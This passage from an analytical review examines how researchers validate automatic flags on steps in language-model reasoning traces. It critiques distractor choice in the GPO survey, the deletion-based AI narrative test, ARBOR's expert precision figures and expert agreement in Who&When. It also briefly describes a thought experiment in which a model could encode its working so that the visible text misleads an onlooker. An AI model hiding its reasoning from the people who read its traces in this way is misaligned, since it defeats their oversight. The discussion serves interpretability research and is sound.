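A random draw would omit all three of the missing rivals about a quarter of the time, so nothing here suggests that anyone picked the options to favour GPO. But the agreement rates depend heavily on the draw. For the date puzzle, the students saw one of 165 possible sets of three distractors, and 73% of those sets leave out step 3. If step 3 had been left out and its 16 supporters had all chosen step 2 instead, agreement would have been 76% rather than 44%. On the items where a rival was missing, including it could have lowered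 agreement.

Longer traces make the problem worse. In a trace of 100 steps, a given rival would be on the list only 3% of the time, and the step GPO flagged would nearly always appear alongside three steps of no special interest. Agreement could rise as traces got longer even if the flags did not improve.

Four of the 15 distractors the students saw fell below the 5% cut-off that examiners often use for a distractor that isn't working: step 1 in the coffee shop, steps 2 and 5 in the counting problem and step 9 in the driving problem. Another five received only three or four votes each. Three distractors received 42 of the 84 votes against GPO: step 3 in the date puzzle, step 5 in the coffee shop and step 10 in the insurance problem.

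Unpopular distractors are common in examinations. Tarrant and colleagues found that 35% of the distractors in their nursing tests fell below the same cut-off, and in *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* the figure was 68%. Questions with unpopular distractors tend to be easier. In one of the nursing tests, an average of 94% of examinees got a question right when none of its distractors worked, compared with 77% when one worked and 60% when two or three did.

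The connection runs both ways, however. Weak distractors make a question easier, but an obvious answer also leaves few votes for any distractor, however good. In the counting problem, the three distractors had 12% of the votes to share, an average of 4% each, so the usual cut-off would reject even an average one. *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment* describes an adjusted cut-off by Raymond and colleagues that falls as the question gets easier:

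cut-off = 0.1 − 0.1 × (share who answer correctly)

If agreeing with GPO counts as answering correctly, the cut-off for the counting problem is 1.2%, and all three of its distractors pass. Of the 15 distractors across the five questions, only step 1 in the coffee shop problem and step 9 in the driving problem fail.

Vote counts alone can't distinguish a bad distractor from an obvious flag, so it helps to look at what the steps contain. Suppose a student can rule out sound or harmless steps but guesses at random among the rest. In each of the first three problems, one option is harmless and three contain or repeat the faulty reasoning, so this student agrees with GPO a third of the time. In the insurance problem, two options are faulty, so the student agrees half the time. In the driving problem, only step 6 affects the answer, so the student always agrees. The average across the five problems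 is 50%, twice the nominal chance rate of 25%.

With that baseline, the survey's mean agreement of 66.4% corrects to about 33%, down from 55%. If the harmless slip in step 3 of the driving problem counts as a fault, the baseline is 40% and the corrected figure is 44%. The assumption also overestimates the students, since 12 of them chose steps in the driving problem that did not affect the answer. The right baseline for real students is probably between 25% and 50%.

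### Would a simpler rule have done as well?

The students' answers can also be used to score other methods of flagging a step. A simple method is to flag the first arithmetic error, but taken literally, this rule works only on the counting problem. The other traces contain faulty reasoning but correct arithmetic, such as 12 ÷ 2 = 6 and $480 − $1,000 = −$520.

A looser version of the rule picks the first listed step that gives a wrong value for something the problem asks about or depends on. It picks the same steps as GPO in the counting, driving and insurance problems. In the date puzzle it picks step 11, where September 2 appears, and 18% of the students agree. The coffee shop problem has no numbers to get wrong, so the choice is random and the expected agreement is 25%. Average agreement across the five items would be about 53%, not far below GPO's 66%.

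If the rule also covers misread questions and bad arguments, it becomes "pick the first listed step that goes wrong" and selects GPO's step on every item, so its agreement rates are identical to GPO's. GPO finds its flags by re-running the model from every step, but a careful reader can apply this rule by hand.

This comparison favours the simple rule, which was easy to find with the flags and votes already known and only has to choose among the four listed steps. Applied to the whole trace, the rule might pick step 2 in the driving or insurance problem, and nobody knows how many students would have agreed. The comparison still shows a gap in the survey. Yu and colleagues distinguish critical steps from first errors, and write that ProcessBench is "not fully aligned" with their aim because it covers only first errors. Students could have shown which of the two they find more critical only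 on an item that listed both as separate options. None of the five items does this, except possibly the date puzzle, where it is debatable which step contains the mistake.

### Five easy problems

All five problems are short and need only everyday arithmetic or common sense. The paper does not give their source. The first three match tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks that the researchers also used to train and test their models. The last two resemble problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

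Simple problems like these suit the survey because a student's opinion about a faulty step is of little use if the student cannot follow the solution. Even simple problems take time. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), 14 people who were rewarded for solving as many GSM8K problems as they could in 15 minutes solved about four each. The GPO survey allowed roughly a minute per item, which would not be enough for most competition mathematics, even with the answers supplied. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, even annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics hesitated over the harder problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions.

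Traces for hard problems are also much longer. In one experiment on long problems, Yu and colleagues used traces that averaged about 190 lines and treated every 15 lines as one step. Four options of that length would contain more text than most of the traces in the survey.

Using easy problems is a limitation, because people agree more readily about errors in them. In ProcessBench, among the faulty solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts all marked the same earliest error in 66.7% of those for GSM8K problems, but in only 47.8% of those for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. These figures exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded, mostly because too few experts agreed. Students would probably also agree with GPO less often on harder problems.

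GPO's flags also seem to matter most on the harder problems. Combined with PPO, GPO improved accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on the competition problems in MATH, compared with 1.7 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.5 on GSM8K. The survey covered flags from BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K, where this version of GPO helped least, and included none from MATH or from AIME, the other competition the researchers used for testing.

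The unexplained choice of these five traces matters more because the researchers had many others to choose from. Before further training, the model failed about 1,300 of the 3,250 test questions from BIG-Bench Hard and about 180 of the 1,320 from GSM8K.

All five traces are also failures, although GPO flags steps in successful traces too during training. A failed trace gives readers a fault to look for, and here the first listed step in which they could find one was always the step GPO flagged. A successful trace may contain no fault, so readers would have to judge which sound step mattered most. The Qwen models that Du and colleagues trained to rate steps from the text alone did much worse on traces with right answers than on traces with wrong ones, and students might well find successful traces harder too.

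## The AI narrative test: forced choice with a measured answer

The GPO survey's only answer key was GPO's own flags, so it couldn't establish whether students who agreed with a flag were right about the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, built a forced-choice test with an independent key. They deleted sentences from reasoning traces, recorded which deletions changed a later sentence, and asked people to pick from four options the sentence whose deletion had changed the later one. The 80 participants were right 29.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On half of the items, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was right only 40% of the time.

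Levy and colleagues call this the AI narrative test because it compares the story readers build from a trace with the dependencies the researchers measured. All its traces end in correct answers, so the test isn't about errors. It is still relevant to flagged errors because it shows how reliable agreement among readers is when there is a measured answer to check it against.

### Finding the influential sentence

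Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each wrote a trace for the same 15 grade-school problems from GSM8K. A step in this study is one sentence. To find out which earlier steps a given sentence (the target) depends on, the researchers did the following:

1. They deleted one earlier step and kept the problem and every other step before the target.
2. They had the same model write the next sentence.
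3. They had a second model rate how similar the new sentence was to the original target, on a scale up to 10.
4. They counted a rating of 2 or below as a change, which made the deleted step influential, and a rating of 8 or above as no change. They did not use the steps with ratings in between.

In symbols, step *c* influences target *t* if

*M*(problem, steps 1 to *t* − 1) ≉ *M*(problem, steps 1 to *t* − 1 without *c*)

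where *M* is the next sentence the model writes and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning.

The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, so each model always wrote its most probable next token and the same text always produced the same continuation. Any change therefore had to come from the deletion. They never deleted the step immediately before the target, because the model would write that step again. They also checked 200 sentences by hand and found that the second model had judged them all accurately.

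### Distractors that the researchers had checked

Every item in the narrative test listed one influential step and three steps whose deletion had left the target unchanged, so a participant who chose one of those three was measurably wrong. The GPO survey picked its distractors at random without this check. A student who chose one disagreed with the flagging method, but might have found a step that mattered nearly as much as the flagged one.

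Verification doesn't make distractors less tempting, however. Levy and colleagues avoided trick options and took the three distractors from the steps that had passed the check. But a step can pass and still look like the obvious cause, and a filler sentence such as "Okay, let's see" can be the right answer. Verification is also limited by the deletion method, which shows only that the model could do without each distractor, not that it didn't use it.

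The instructions were much clearer than those of the GPO survey. Participants had to choose the "crucial" step, described as the one without which the model would write a significantly different target. A hint showed how the altered sentence began. The items used only targets within the first 20 steps, to keep the reading short. The correct answer appeared about equally often in each of the four positions.

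The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All spoke English as a first language and had at least a bachelor's degree. They answered 50 items and three attention checks in about an hour and were paid the equivalent of £11 an hour. Those who scored in the top half earned £2 extra, and those in the top quarter earned a further £3. Of the 84 people, 80 passed the attention checks. The researchers registered their design and analysis plan in advance.

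### The scores

The last column applies the correction for guessing, which is not in the paper:

| Items | Correct answers | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 29.3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces | 37.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3 traces | 20.9% | −5% |

One figure caption in the paper gives the overall score as 29.0%, but the results for the two models average 29.3%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or engineering, people with a master's degree and people who often used AI did no better than others. How well participants expected to do was unrelated to their scores. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each item, and taking longer did not help.

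The negative figure for Qwen3 suggests that the distractors drew people away from the right answer. Some participants, however, seem to have had real insight into the DeepSeek items. Scores on those items had a standard deviation of 16.6 points, while luck alone would produce about 10 points on 25 items. Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal, which fits the overall scores better than it fits the DeepSeek items.

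With 80 participants, the overall score is clearly above 25% for these 50 items, but it may not be for other items. If the share of correct answers varied between items about as much as agreement did between the five GPO items, the 95% confidence interval across items would run from about 24% to 34%. Even 34% would be a poor score. The researchers' regression also treated the participants as a random sample but not the items, so the difference between the two models is probably less certain than the regression suggests.

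Participants agreed with one another more often than they would have by guessing. On 25 of the 50 items, at least half of the 80 participants chose the same option, which would almost never happen if everyone guessed. That option was right on 10 of the 25 items, or 40%. The paper's abstract gives 42%, which must be a mistake, because no whole number of items out of 25 makes 42%. The most popular option was also right on 40% of all 50 items, so it was no more reliable when at least half of the participants chose it.

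### An item that most people got wrong

In one of the printed items, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The question is how many the three cities have together. Qwen3's trace, slightly shortened, goes like this:

| Step | Content | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening filler | |
| 2 | Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston | |
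| 3 | Charleston has four times as many as Seattle | A |
| 4 | The task is to find the total, given that Seattle has 20 | |
| 5 | Filler about breaking the problem down | |
| 6 | A plan to note down the information | B |
| 7 | Seattle has 20 sheep | C |
| 8 | "That's straightforward" | D |
| 9 | Charleston has four times as many as Seattle | |
| Target | If Seattle has 20, Charleston has 4 × 20 | |

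The right answer is C, but at least half of the participants chose A. Without step 7, the model wrote a plan to find Toulouse's number once it had Charleston's, instead of writing the target. A is a sensible choice because the target multiplies by four and the four first appears in step 3. But step 9 repeats step 3, so the model wrote the same target without step 3.

A careful reader could have reached C. Step 9 is a reason to rule out A, and the altered sentence in the hint no longer mentions the number 20. But 20 appears in steps 4 and 7 of the trace and in the problem. Deleting step 7 therefore took no information away from the model, but it changed what the model wrote next, for a reason the text doesn't show.

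The majority was also wrong on three other printed items:

| Problem | Target | Most common choice | Influential step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on a house | A 100% increase is doubling | A 100% increase would double the value | The repairs raised the value by 150% |
| Interrupted download | Does restarting lose the earlier progress? | Carla has to restart from the beginning | A plan to break the problem into parts |
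| Discounted glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see" |

In the house and download problems, as in the sheep problem, people chose the step that shared the most content with the target. A reader would follow a human argument the same way, and this often works. It fails when the model can get the same content elsewhere. For example, a model hardly needs a step stating that a 100% increase is a doubling, because it already has that information.

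### Agreement without knowledge of the model

These results undermine the common practice of validating flags by measuring how often people agree with them. If an automatic method always flagged the influential step in each item of the narrative test, readers in a survey like GPO's would agree with it 29.3% of the time, barely above chance. If a second method always flagged the option most popular with readers, agreement would be at least 25% on every item and at least 50% on half of them. The second method would score higher, although 60% of its flags would be wrong.

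High agreement therefore shows that a flag is plausible, but not that it is faithful. Four of the five GPO items would pass the 50% mark that Levy and colleagues used for a shared choice. GPO's flags may still describe the model accurately, but the students' votes are weak evidence that they do.

People's shared choices still probably contain some information about the model, though far less than their confidence in a survey might suggest. If the shared choices were right only by luck, the chance of 10 or more correct out of 25 would be about 7%, and the chance of 20 or more out of 50 would be a little over 1%. These calculations treat the items as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because several of the printed items that the majority got right come from a single trace about a dance class.

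*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how a text can guide a model without explaining the model's computation. It describes a trace as stored state, meaning the information a process needs to continue. A post adapted from the paper compares the model to someone whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word to a whiteboard each time. To find the ninth Fibonacci number, this person might write 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The person needs these numbers to work out the next one, but the board doesn't show the additions. The person could even add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, which would mislead an onlooker.

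The thought experiment shows that text can be useful without being an explanation. It is not evidence that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3 uses a private code. A repeated sentence is enough to explain why the popular answer to the sheep item was wrong, so that item doesn't require a private code either.

A different kind of experiment also suggests that the wording of a trace contains too little information to show which steps matter. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) divides the steps in a trace into important and removable ones. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could detect a step's importance before the model wrote the next steps. The text alone was not enough to tell the two kinds of step apart accurately. Importance also had little to do with a step's position, length or type, which are the obvious clues for a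 reader.

### Does deletion find what drove the model?

The argument so far assumes that the deletion method gives the right answers. There are good reasons to doubt some of them.

Facts that appear twice in a trace are one problem for the method, because deleting either copy may change nothing. The method then counts neither copy as influential, even though the model would fail if both were deleted. The same issue arose with Drew's order in the coffee shop item. Participants in the narrative test who chose a repeated fact may have been right that the model used it, but their answer was wrong because the question asked what would happen if only that step were missing.

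This matters for errors too, because models often repeat their mistakes. In the coffee shop trace, steps 4, 5 and 6 all contain the faulty argument. Deleting any one of them might leave the answer unchanged, and the deletion method would then count all three as having no effect. Researchers would have to delete all three together to see their effect.

A model can also write a deleted sentence again. In the download problem, the influential step was a plan to break the problem into parts. Without it, the model's next sentence was "Let me break it down step by step," which more or less restored the plan. The model might then have asked about the lost progress a sentence or two later. The researchers tried to prevent this by never deleting the step right before the target, but here the deleted step came three places before the target. The repeated deletion that Macar and colleagues use would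 probably have handled this case better.

Using temperature 0 can also exaggerate small effects and hide large ones. Suppose that in the glasses problem the model has a 51% probability of stopping for a check and a 49% probability of stating the total. At temperature 0 it always stops for a check. If deleting "Okay, let's see" shifts two percentage points from the first option to the second, the model always states the total, and the method records a changed sentence. Many runs at an ordinary temperature would show almost no effect. A deletion that lowers the target's probability from 99% to 55% has a large effect, but the model still writes the target at temperature 0, so the method records no change.

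Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that such changes can be misleading. Levy and Goldberg worked on both this study and the narrative test. The team changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed in 14.1%. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender could therefore have been sensitivity to any edit. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one of about the same size. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests in their reanalysis of an earlier medical study were significant, though a gender bias in a task about people's occupations remained clear.

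The narrative test has no such control. To add one, researchers could reword "Okay, let's see" instead of deleting it. If the model again failed to stop for a check, we could learn little about that particular sentence from the deletion. The three verified distractors are some reassurance, since the target survived at least three other deletions. But the researchers chose those steps because the target had survived, so they don't show how sensitive it was to edits in general.

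Noise in the answer key can explain only part of the low score. If half of the 50 keys were arbitrary, nobody could do better than guess on those items, and a perfect reader would score about 63%. Participants scored 29.3%. After correcting for guessing, that would mean they recognised the influential step on only about 11% of the remaining items. The true figure could be higher if attractive distractors pulled people below chance on some items, but the score still indicates that participants knew very little about what deletion does.

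### From influential sentences to failed answers

The narrative test measures the effect on one sentence, whereas error attribution is about the final answer. The altered sentence in the sheep problem still leads to the same total of 260. This is probably typical, because both models solved all 15 problems, and a model that finds a problem easy can reach the answer by many routes. Du and colleagues found that traces for GSM8K were less likely than traces for the much harder AIME problems to contain any step with a clear effect on the final answer. Many of the influential steps in the narrative test may therefore have affected only the order or wording of the solution. Someone who can't predict that a model will pause to check its work may still be able to identify the step that led to a wrong answer.

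Failed traces could also be easier to read than correct ones. Du and colleagues looked at the 0.5% of steps that their trained models rated most important. In failed traces on held-out problems, 55% to 60% of those steps had a clear effect, close to the limit set by measurement noise. In correct traces, only 8% to 16% did. Easily spotted final-answer lines may explain part of this advantage, and obvious mistakes may explain some of the rest. When the researchers included the top 2% of steps, performance in failed traces fell to about half the limit.

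These results concern steps that moved a model towards its final answer, right or wrong. Du and colleagues also tested predictions of how each step changed the chance of a correct answer, which is what GPO uses to flag steps, and those predictions were worse. The finding that failed traces were easier to read may therefore not apply to the steps GPO flags.

The strongest reason to be cautious about applying the narrative test to errors is that finding a mistake is a different task, which doesn't require knowledge of the model. Levy and colleagues accept this in their post on *State over Tokens*, writing that carefully checking each step can support trust in an answer. That trust comes from the reader's own check, not from insight into the process behind the text.

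But a flag for the cause of a failure also implies that the faulty step produced the wrong answer. Like the questions in the narrative test, this claim is about dependence, though it is often easier to judge. Judging it is hardest in a trace with several faults, such as the pet insurance trace, where readers have to decide which fault the model relied on.

How far the narrative test applies to flagged reasoning errors therefore depends on what the flag means. The test gives almost no reason to distrust agreement among competent readers about a flag on the first error. It counts most against using agreement to validate flags based on deletion, because those flags are nearly the same kind of claim as the test's answer key. It is less direct evidence about flags based on success rates, such as GPO's. Readers' agreement about a flag on the root cause needs support from an experiment, such as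 correcting the step and letting the model continue.

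## ARBOR: experts accept or reject flagged steps from rival methods

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed experts one flagged step at a time and asked whether it was a particular kind of failure. The experts could therefore reject a flag outright, whereas participants in a forced-choice survey have to pick one of the options even if they think none is at fault. The experts reached a decision on 176 of ARBOR's flags and confirmed 110 of them, or 63%. They also judged steps flagged by six simpler methods, a comparison missing from the GPO survey. ARBOR did far better than these methods on some kinds of failure and about the same on others.

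### How ARBOR flags a step

ARBOR represents a trace as a tree. Each node holds something the model has proposed or worked out, and the branches are the alternatives it has tried. A language model first labels every step by what it does, such as deriving a result, checking one or making an assumption. An ordinary program then updates the tree, for example by adding a node for a new idea or closing a rejected branch. The program compares each step with the tree as it stood just before and flags the step if it meets one of eleven definitions of failure.

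In one of the printed traces, the model is playing the 24 Game, which requires making 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. The numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10. The model calculates that 6 ÷ (10 − 8) = 3 and continues, "Then 8 * 3 = 24." The arithmetic is correct, but the model has already used its only 8, so ARBOR flags the step as an infeasible derivation. The model then rejects the expression because it leaves out the 4, without mentioning that it uses 8 twice.

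The failures fall into three groups. Unsupported deduction includes infeasible derivations and wrong verdicts from the model's own checks. Repetition means redoing earlier work without gaining anything. Underthinking means leaving a line of reasoning that could still succeed, or leaving a correct solution to try something else.

Li and colleagues also used logic puzzles about who lives in which house and planning problems such as stacking blocks. All three tasks have clear rules and a finite number of possibilities, so the program can calculate whether a branch could still lead to a correct solution. This isn't possible for open-ended reasoning or most mathematical proofs. The researchers tuned ARBOR only on traces from the Qwen3 family of models and would have to tune and test it again for another family.

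### Precision by type of failure

Four researchers in natural language processing, all unpaid volunteers, judged 422 cards. Each card showed a flagged step, the steps around it, and the failure it was flagged for. The rater either answered whether the step was an example of that failure or chose "undecided". Precision is the share of flags that the raters confirmed, excluding those marked "undecided".

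The rival methods rely on signals in or near a step: similar wording in the passage just before it, repeated phrases, words that announce a change of approach, text that follows a correct answer, a low score from a process reward model, or the model's low confidence in its own words. Li and colleagues set the thresholds for most of these methods so that each flagged about as much text as ARBOR did.

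| Failure | ARBOR | Rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported deduction | 78% (35 of 45) | Process reward model 9% (4 of 43), low confidence 11% (5 of 44) |
| Repetition | 64% (28 of 44) | Similar wording 62% (28 of 45), repeated phrases 49% (22 of 45) |
| Underthinking: leaving a workable line | 32% (14 of 44) | Switch words 27% (12 of 44) |
| Underthinking: leaving a correct solution | 77% (33 of 43) | Text after a correct answer 11% (5 of 45) |

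ARBOR has no clear advantage in the two middle rows. Its lead on abandoned lines comes from two cards, and with samples of this size the true difference could range from about 15 points in favour of switch words to 24 points in favour of ARBOR. The gaps in the other two rows are much too large to be due to chance.

The comparison for unsupported deduction still gives ARBOR several advantages. Raters judged its flags against two specific failures, infeasible derivations and false verdicts, but judged the rivals' flags on whether the step was wrong in general. The process reward model had to flag the lowest-scoring 1% to 2% of steps in a trace, however good those steps were. ARBOR also uses the rules of each puzzle to calculate what remains possible, which the rival signals cannot do. The comparison omits the most obvious competitor, a general-purpose model asked to find the faulty step. The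 result is therefore good evidence that tracking earlier steps helps in puzzles like these, but weaker evidence about how ARBOR compares with the best alternative.

The overall precision of 63% depends on how many cards of each type the researchers made. Weighting each type by how much text it covers in the full set of traces would raise precision to about 67%, by a rough calculation, so their choice made little difference. They made no cards for premature finalization, where the model commits to an answer that fails the puzzle's own test. This failure is the one most strongly associated with wrong answers, though largely by definition.

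### Who judged which cards

Only one rater read each card, so there is no way to measure agreement between raters or to tell whether a rejected card reflects a bad flag or a rater's mistake.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers divided the cards among the raters or whether the raters knew which method had flagged a step. Within a category, the question had the same wording for ARBOR and its rivals, which helps hide the source. But only ARBOR had cards about infeasible derivations and false verdicts, so a rater who knew the design could have recognised those as ARBOR's.

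The raters may also have differed in how willing they were to give a verdict. They initially marked 11 cards about abandoned lines of reasoning as undecided, and seven of these came from one rater, three from another, one from a third and none from the fourth. If they had shared the cards equally and been equally willing to decide, one of them would have marked seven or more only about 3% of the time. The cards may also have been divided unevenly.

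### Recall depends on the cards

A method can have high precision and still miss most failures. Researchers usually measure this with recall, the share of all real failures that a method finds, but calculating recall requires a complete list of failures, which nobody had. Li and colleagues instead used pooled recall. They collected the flagged steps that raters had confirmed, across all methods, and counted how many each method had found.

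A mistake that every method missed never appears on a card, so it can't lower any method's pooled recall. Suppose a set of traces contains ten mistakes, of which ARBOR flags four, a rival flags one other, and no method flags the remaining five. ARBOR's true recall is 40%, but its pooled recall is four out of five, or 80%.

Pooled recall also depends on how many cards each method gets. Of the 44 steps in the pool for unsupported deduction, 35 came from ARBOR's cards and 9 from those of the two rival methods, so ARBOR's pooled recall was 80%. That figure mostly reflects its high precision. If the researchers had made twice as many ARBOR cards and raters had confirmed the same share, pooled recall would have risen to about 89% without any change in the method. For infeasible derivations alone, ARBOR's pooled recall was 100% because no other method had cards in that category.

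The figures are more informative for repetition, where the methods shared a pool of 65 confirmed steps. ARBOR flagged 37% of these, and the similar-wording method flagged 45%. ARBOR therefore missed most of the steps that raters considered repetitive, even counting only steps that reached a card.

### What counts as repetition

ARBOR defines repetition more narrowly than people usually do. For example, if the model repeats a calculation for a different goal, ARBOR counts this as legitimate reuse. But it can also detect repetition that is worded differently. In one trace, the model rejects (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) = 30 and three steps later proposes (2 * 3) * (2 + 3), which ARBOR flags because it is the same calculation for the same purpose.

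To see where the raters drew the line, the researchers gave one of them another 45 steps that restated something, each alongside the earlier step. The rater called 21 of them repetition. The answer depended strongly on what the model had restated:

| Restated content | Called repetition |
|---|---|
| Information given in the puzzle | 5 of 20 |
| The model's own earlier results | 16 of 25 |

This rater seems to have found it reasonable for the model to restate the puzzle, but often wasteful for it to restate its own results. Counting restated results as repetition would raise ARBOR's recall on this rater's cards from 36% to 43%. Most of the gap would remain, and the other three raters might have judged restatements differently.

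The layout of the cards may have contributed too. The similar-wording method compares a passage with the one just before it, so a rater could see both at once. The results that ARBOR flagged as re-derived first appeared typically 29 to 70 steps earlier, depending on the task. If a card showed only nearby steps, the rater could not check whether the result had appeared before.

Li and colleagues also examined why this rater had rejected 12 ARBOR flags in the main review. They attributed three rejections to errors in labelling the steps and three to the rater's reading of the definitions. In five others, the model had expressed doubt while finishing its solution, which the rater considered part of finishing. The last flag was on a line of reasoning that the model had abandoned for a true stated reason. On this account, most of the rejections were disputes about what counts as a failure. However,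 the researchers were judging their own method, and they looked for explanations only where the rater had disagreed with it.

### Showing raters the method's own check

Abandoned lines of reasoning are hard to judge because the rater has to know whether the model could have made them work. In a trace with the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, the model tries to make 24 as 12 × 2, fails to find a 2 and moves on. It could have made the 2 from 8 − 7 + 1. A rater who doesn't spot this may reasonably conclude that the model was right to move on.

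This makes the low precision for abandoned lines hard to interpret. The program is better than someone reading a card at calculating whether four numbers can make 24, so some of the rejected flags may have been correct. But the program can still be wrong if it misidentifies which line the model is pursuing. On a reference set of planning traces, the model that labels the steps mislabeled 8.2% of them in all five of its attempts.

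When the raters couldn't decide on the 11 cards, the researchers showed them the program's verdict on whether the line was still workable, along with the history of that line. The raters then settled nine of the cards and agreed with the program on seven. (The paper goes on to list three disagreements, so one of these numbers must be off by one.)

There is a good case for calling this better information, because the raters had lacked a fact and the program supplied it, with context that the card had left out. They also did not simply approve ARBOR's flags, since they confirmed only one of the three that they newly decided. But a confident verdict is most likely to sway people who have no opinion of their own to defend, and these raters had none. They agreed with the program in seven of nine cases, which is weak evidence that they followed it at all, because coin tosses would produce at least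 seven agreements about 9% of the time.

Influence of this kind can be strong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) asked crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations by theme. Without help, a majority of five people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. The themes were a matter of interpretation and the workers weren't experts, so the effect on ARBOR's raters may have been much smaller.

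The published precision for abandoned lines includes the nine answers that raters gave after seeing the check. Without them, it would be 13 of 41 (32%) for ARBOR and 10 of 38 (26%) for switch words, so the extra information hardly changed the comparison. A second look can change results much more when researchers apply it only to disagreements. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026), a blind reading matched a committee's verdict in 72 of 100 cases. A second reading of 16 cases where the committee had unanimously disagreed with the reader raised this to 83. Nobody reread the cases where the reader and committee already agreed, so agreement could only go up.

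Separating information from influence requires people to answer both before and after seeing the AI's judgment. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in knee X-rays, giving one diagnosis before they saw the AI's and a final one after. The measured improvement depended on the answer key. AI assistance raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% according to the X-rays' original labels. When the key came from a panel of radiologists, who considered only 27 of the 50 images clear enough to classify, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that could have been chance. In ARBOR's follow-up, the raters' first answer was always "undecided", so the two answers can't show whether the check would have changed a firm opinion.

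### Accepting a step or choosing between steps

Reviewing one step at a time has advantages over forced choice. A rater can reject a flag, and there are no weak distractors to inflate the result. Raters can also answer "undecided". In a forced choice, the 11 uncertain answers would have become guesses, and the researchers would not have learned that one question was hard to answer from the text.

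However, the format has no fixed chance rate. A rater who accepts every flag gives every method a precision of 100%, and the correction for guessing can't fix this. Rival methods provide the necessary baseline, as long as raters answer the same question about each. ARBOR's raters rejected about nine in ten of the process reward model's flags, so they weren't accepting every flag they saw.

Other reviewers may be less critical. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, answering the question "Is this correct?" They caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They also rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the right one. But people can also err towards rejection. Only 21% of participants accepted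 one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, makes reviewers select a label themselves to discourage automatic approval. They still see the AI's suggestion first, so it may still influence their choice.

A yes-or-no question also can't establish that the flagged step was the worst one. Almost every 24 Game trace contains at least one step that ARBOR flags, yet 78% of the traces end in a correct answer. A rater who confirms a flag agrees that the step is faulty, but not necessarily that it affected the answer. Li and colleagues studied that separately by tracing which steps each answer depended on. In the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on an infeasible derivation, compared with 1% of right ones. The gap is partly due to the rules of the game, since an expression that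 uses a number twice can't be a right answer. In the house puzzles, where the link is less automatic, the figures were 35% and 15%.

Raters might well confirm the same flag and still disagree about where the reasoning failed. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step of the first error. One remedy is to ask reviewers to check other steps too. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) had an inspector read the step that a GPT model had identified as the first error and search everything before it for an earlier one. This works for first errors, but someone checking a root cause would also have to read the steps after it.

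A study can also combine choice with rejection. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had an education researcher compare 855 pairs of label sets for teachers' messages, without knowing whether people or AI models had produced them. The researcher could prefer either set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. If a rater compared two flagged steps instead, the same four answers would show which method's flag the rater preferred and whether it was any good. However, a single expert made all the judgements, so, as with ARBOR's study, nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed.

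## How far experts agree when they must find the failing step themselves

The ARBOR raters judged steps that a method had already picked out. Searching a whole run for the failing step is harder, and experts who do so often name different steps. Their agreement is close to perfect on short puzzles with mechanical rules but can fall below half on difficult problems. This limits how much agreement any survey of flagged steps can find, because a flagged step can't match every expert's choice if the experts choose different steps.

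Much of the evidence comes from systems in which several AI agents share a task. One agent might plan, another browse the web and a third write code. Each message or action in the log counts as a step.

### One decisive step per run

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs with logs of 5 to 130 steps. Three experts each spent between 23 and 31 hours labeling the runs. For every run, they had to name one responsible agent and one decisive step.

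A mistake is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the label goes to the earliest. With *Z* = 1 for a failed run and *Z* = 0 for a successful one, the decisive step is the smallest *t* for which

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run corrected at step *t*) = 0

Zhang and colleagues write that after the correction, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs every later mistake too, so the first error in a run would nearly always be decisive. In the coat trace from the first section, the decisive error would be the harmless slip in step 2. But the experts had a written guideline to blame the agent that had made the most serious mistake. In the coat trace, that mistake is in step 3, where the model adds the two percentages.

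The guideline also allowed for "some subjectivity" and required the experts to choose an agent for every run, even if none had made an obvious mistake.

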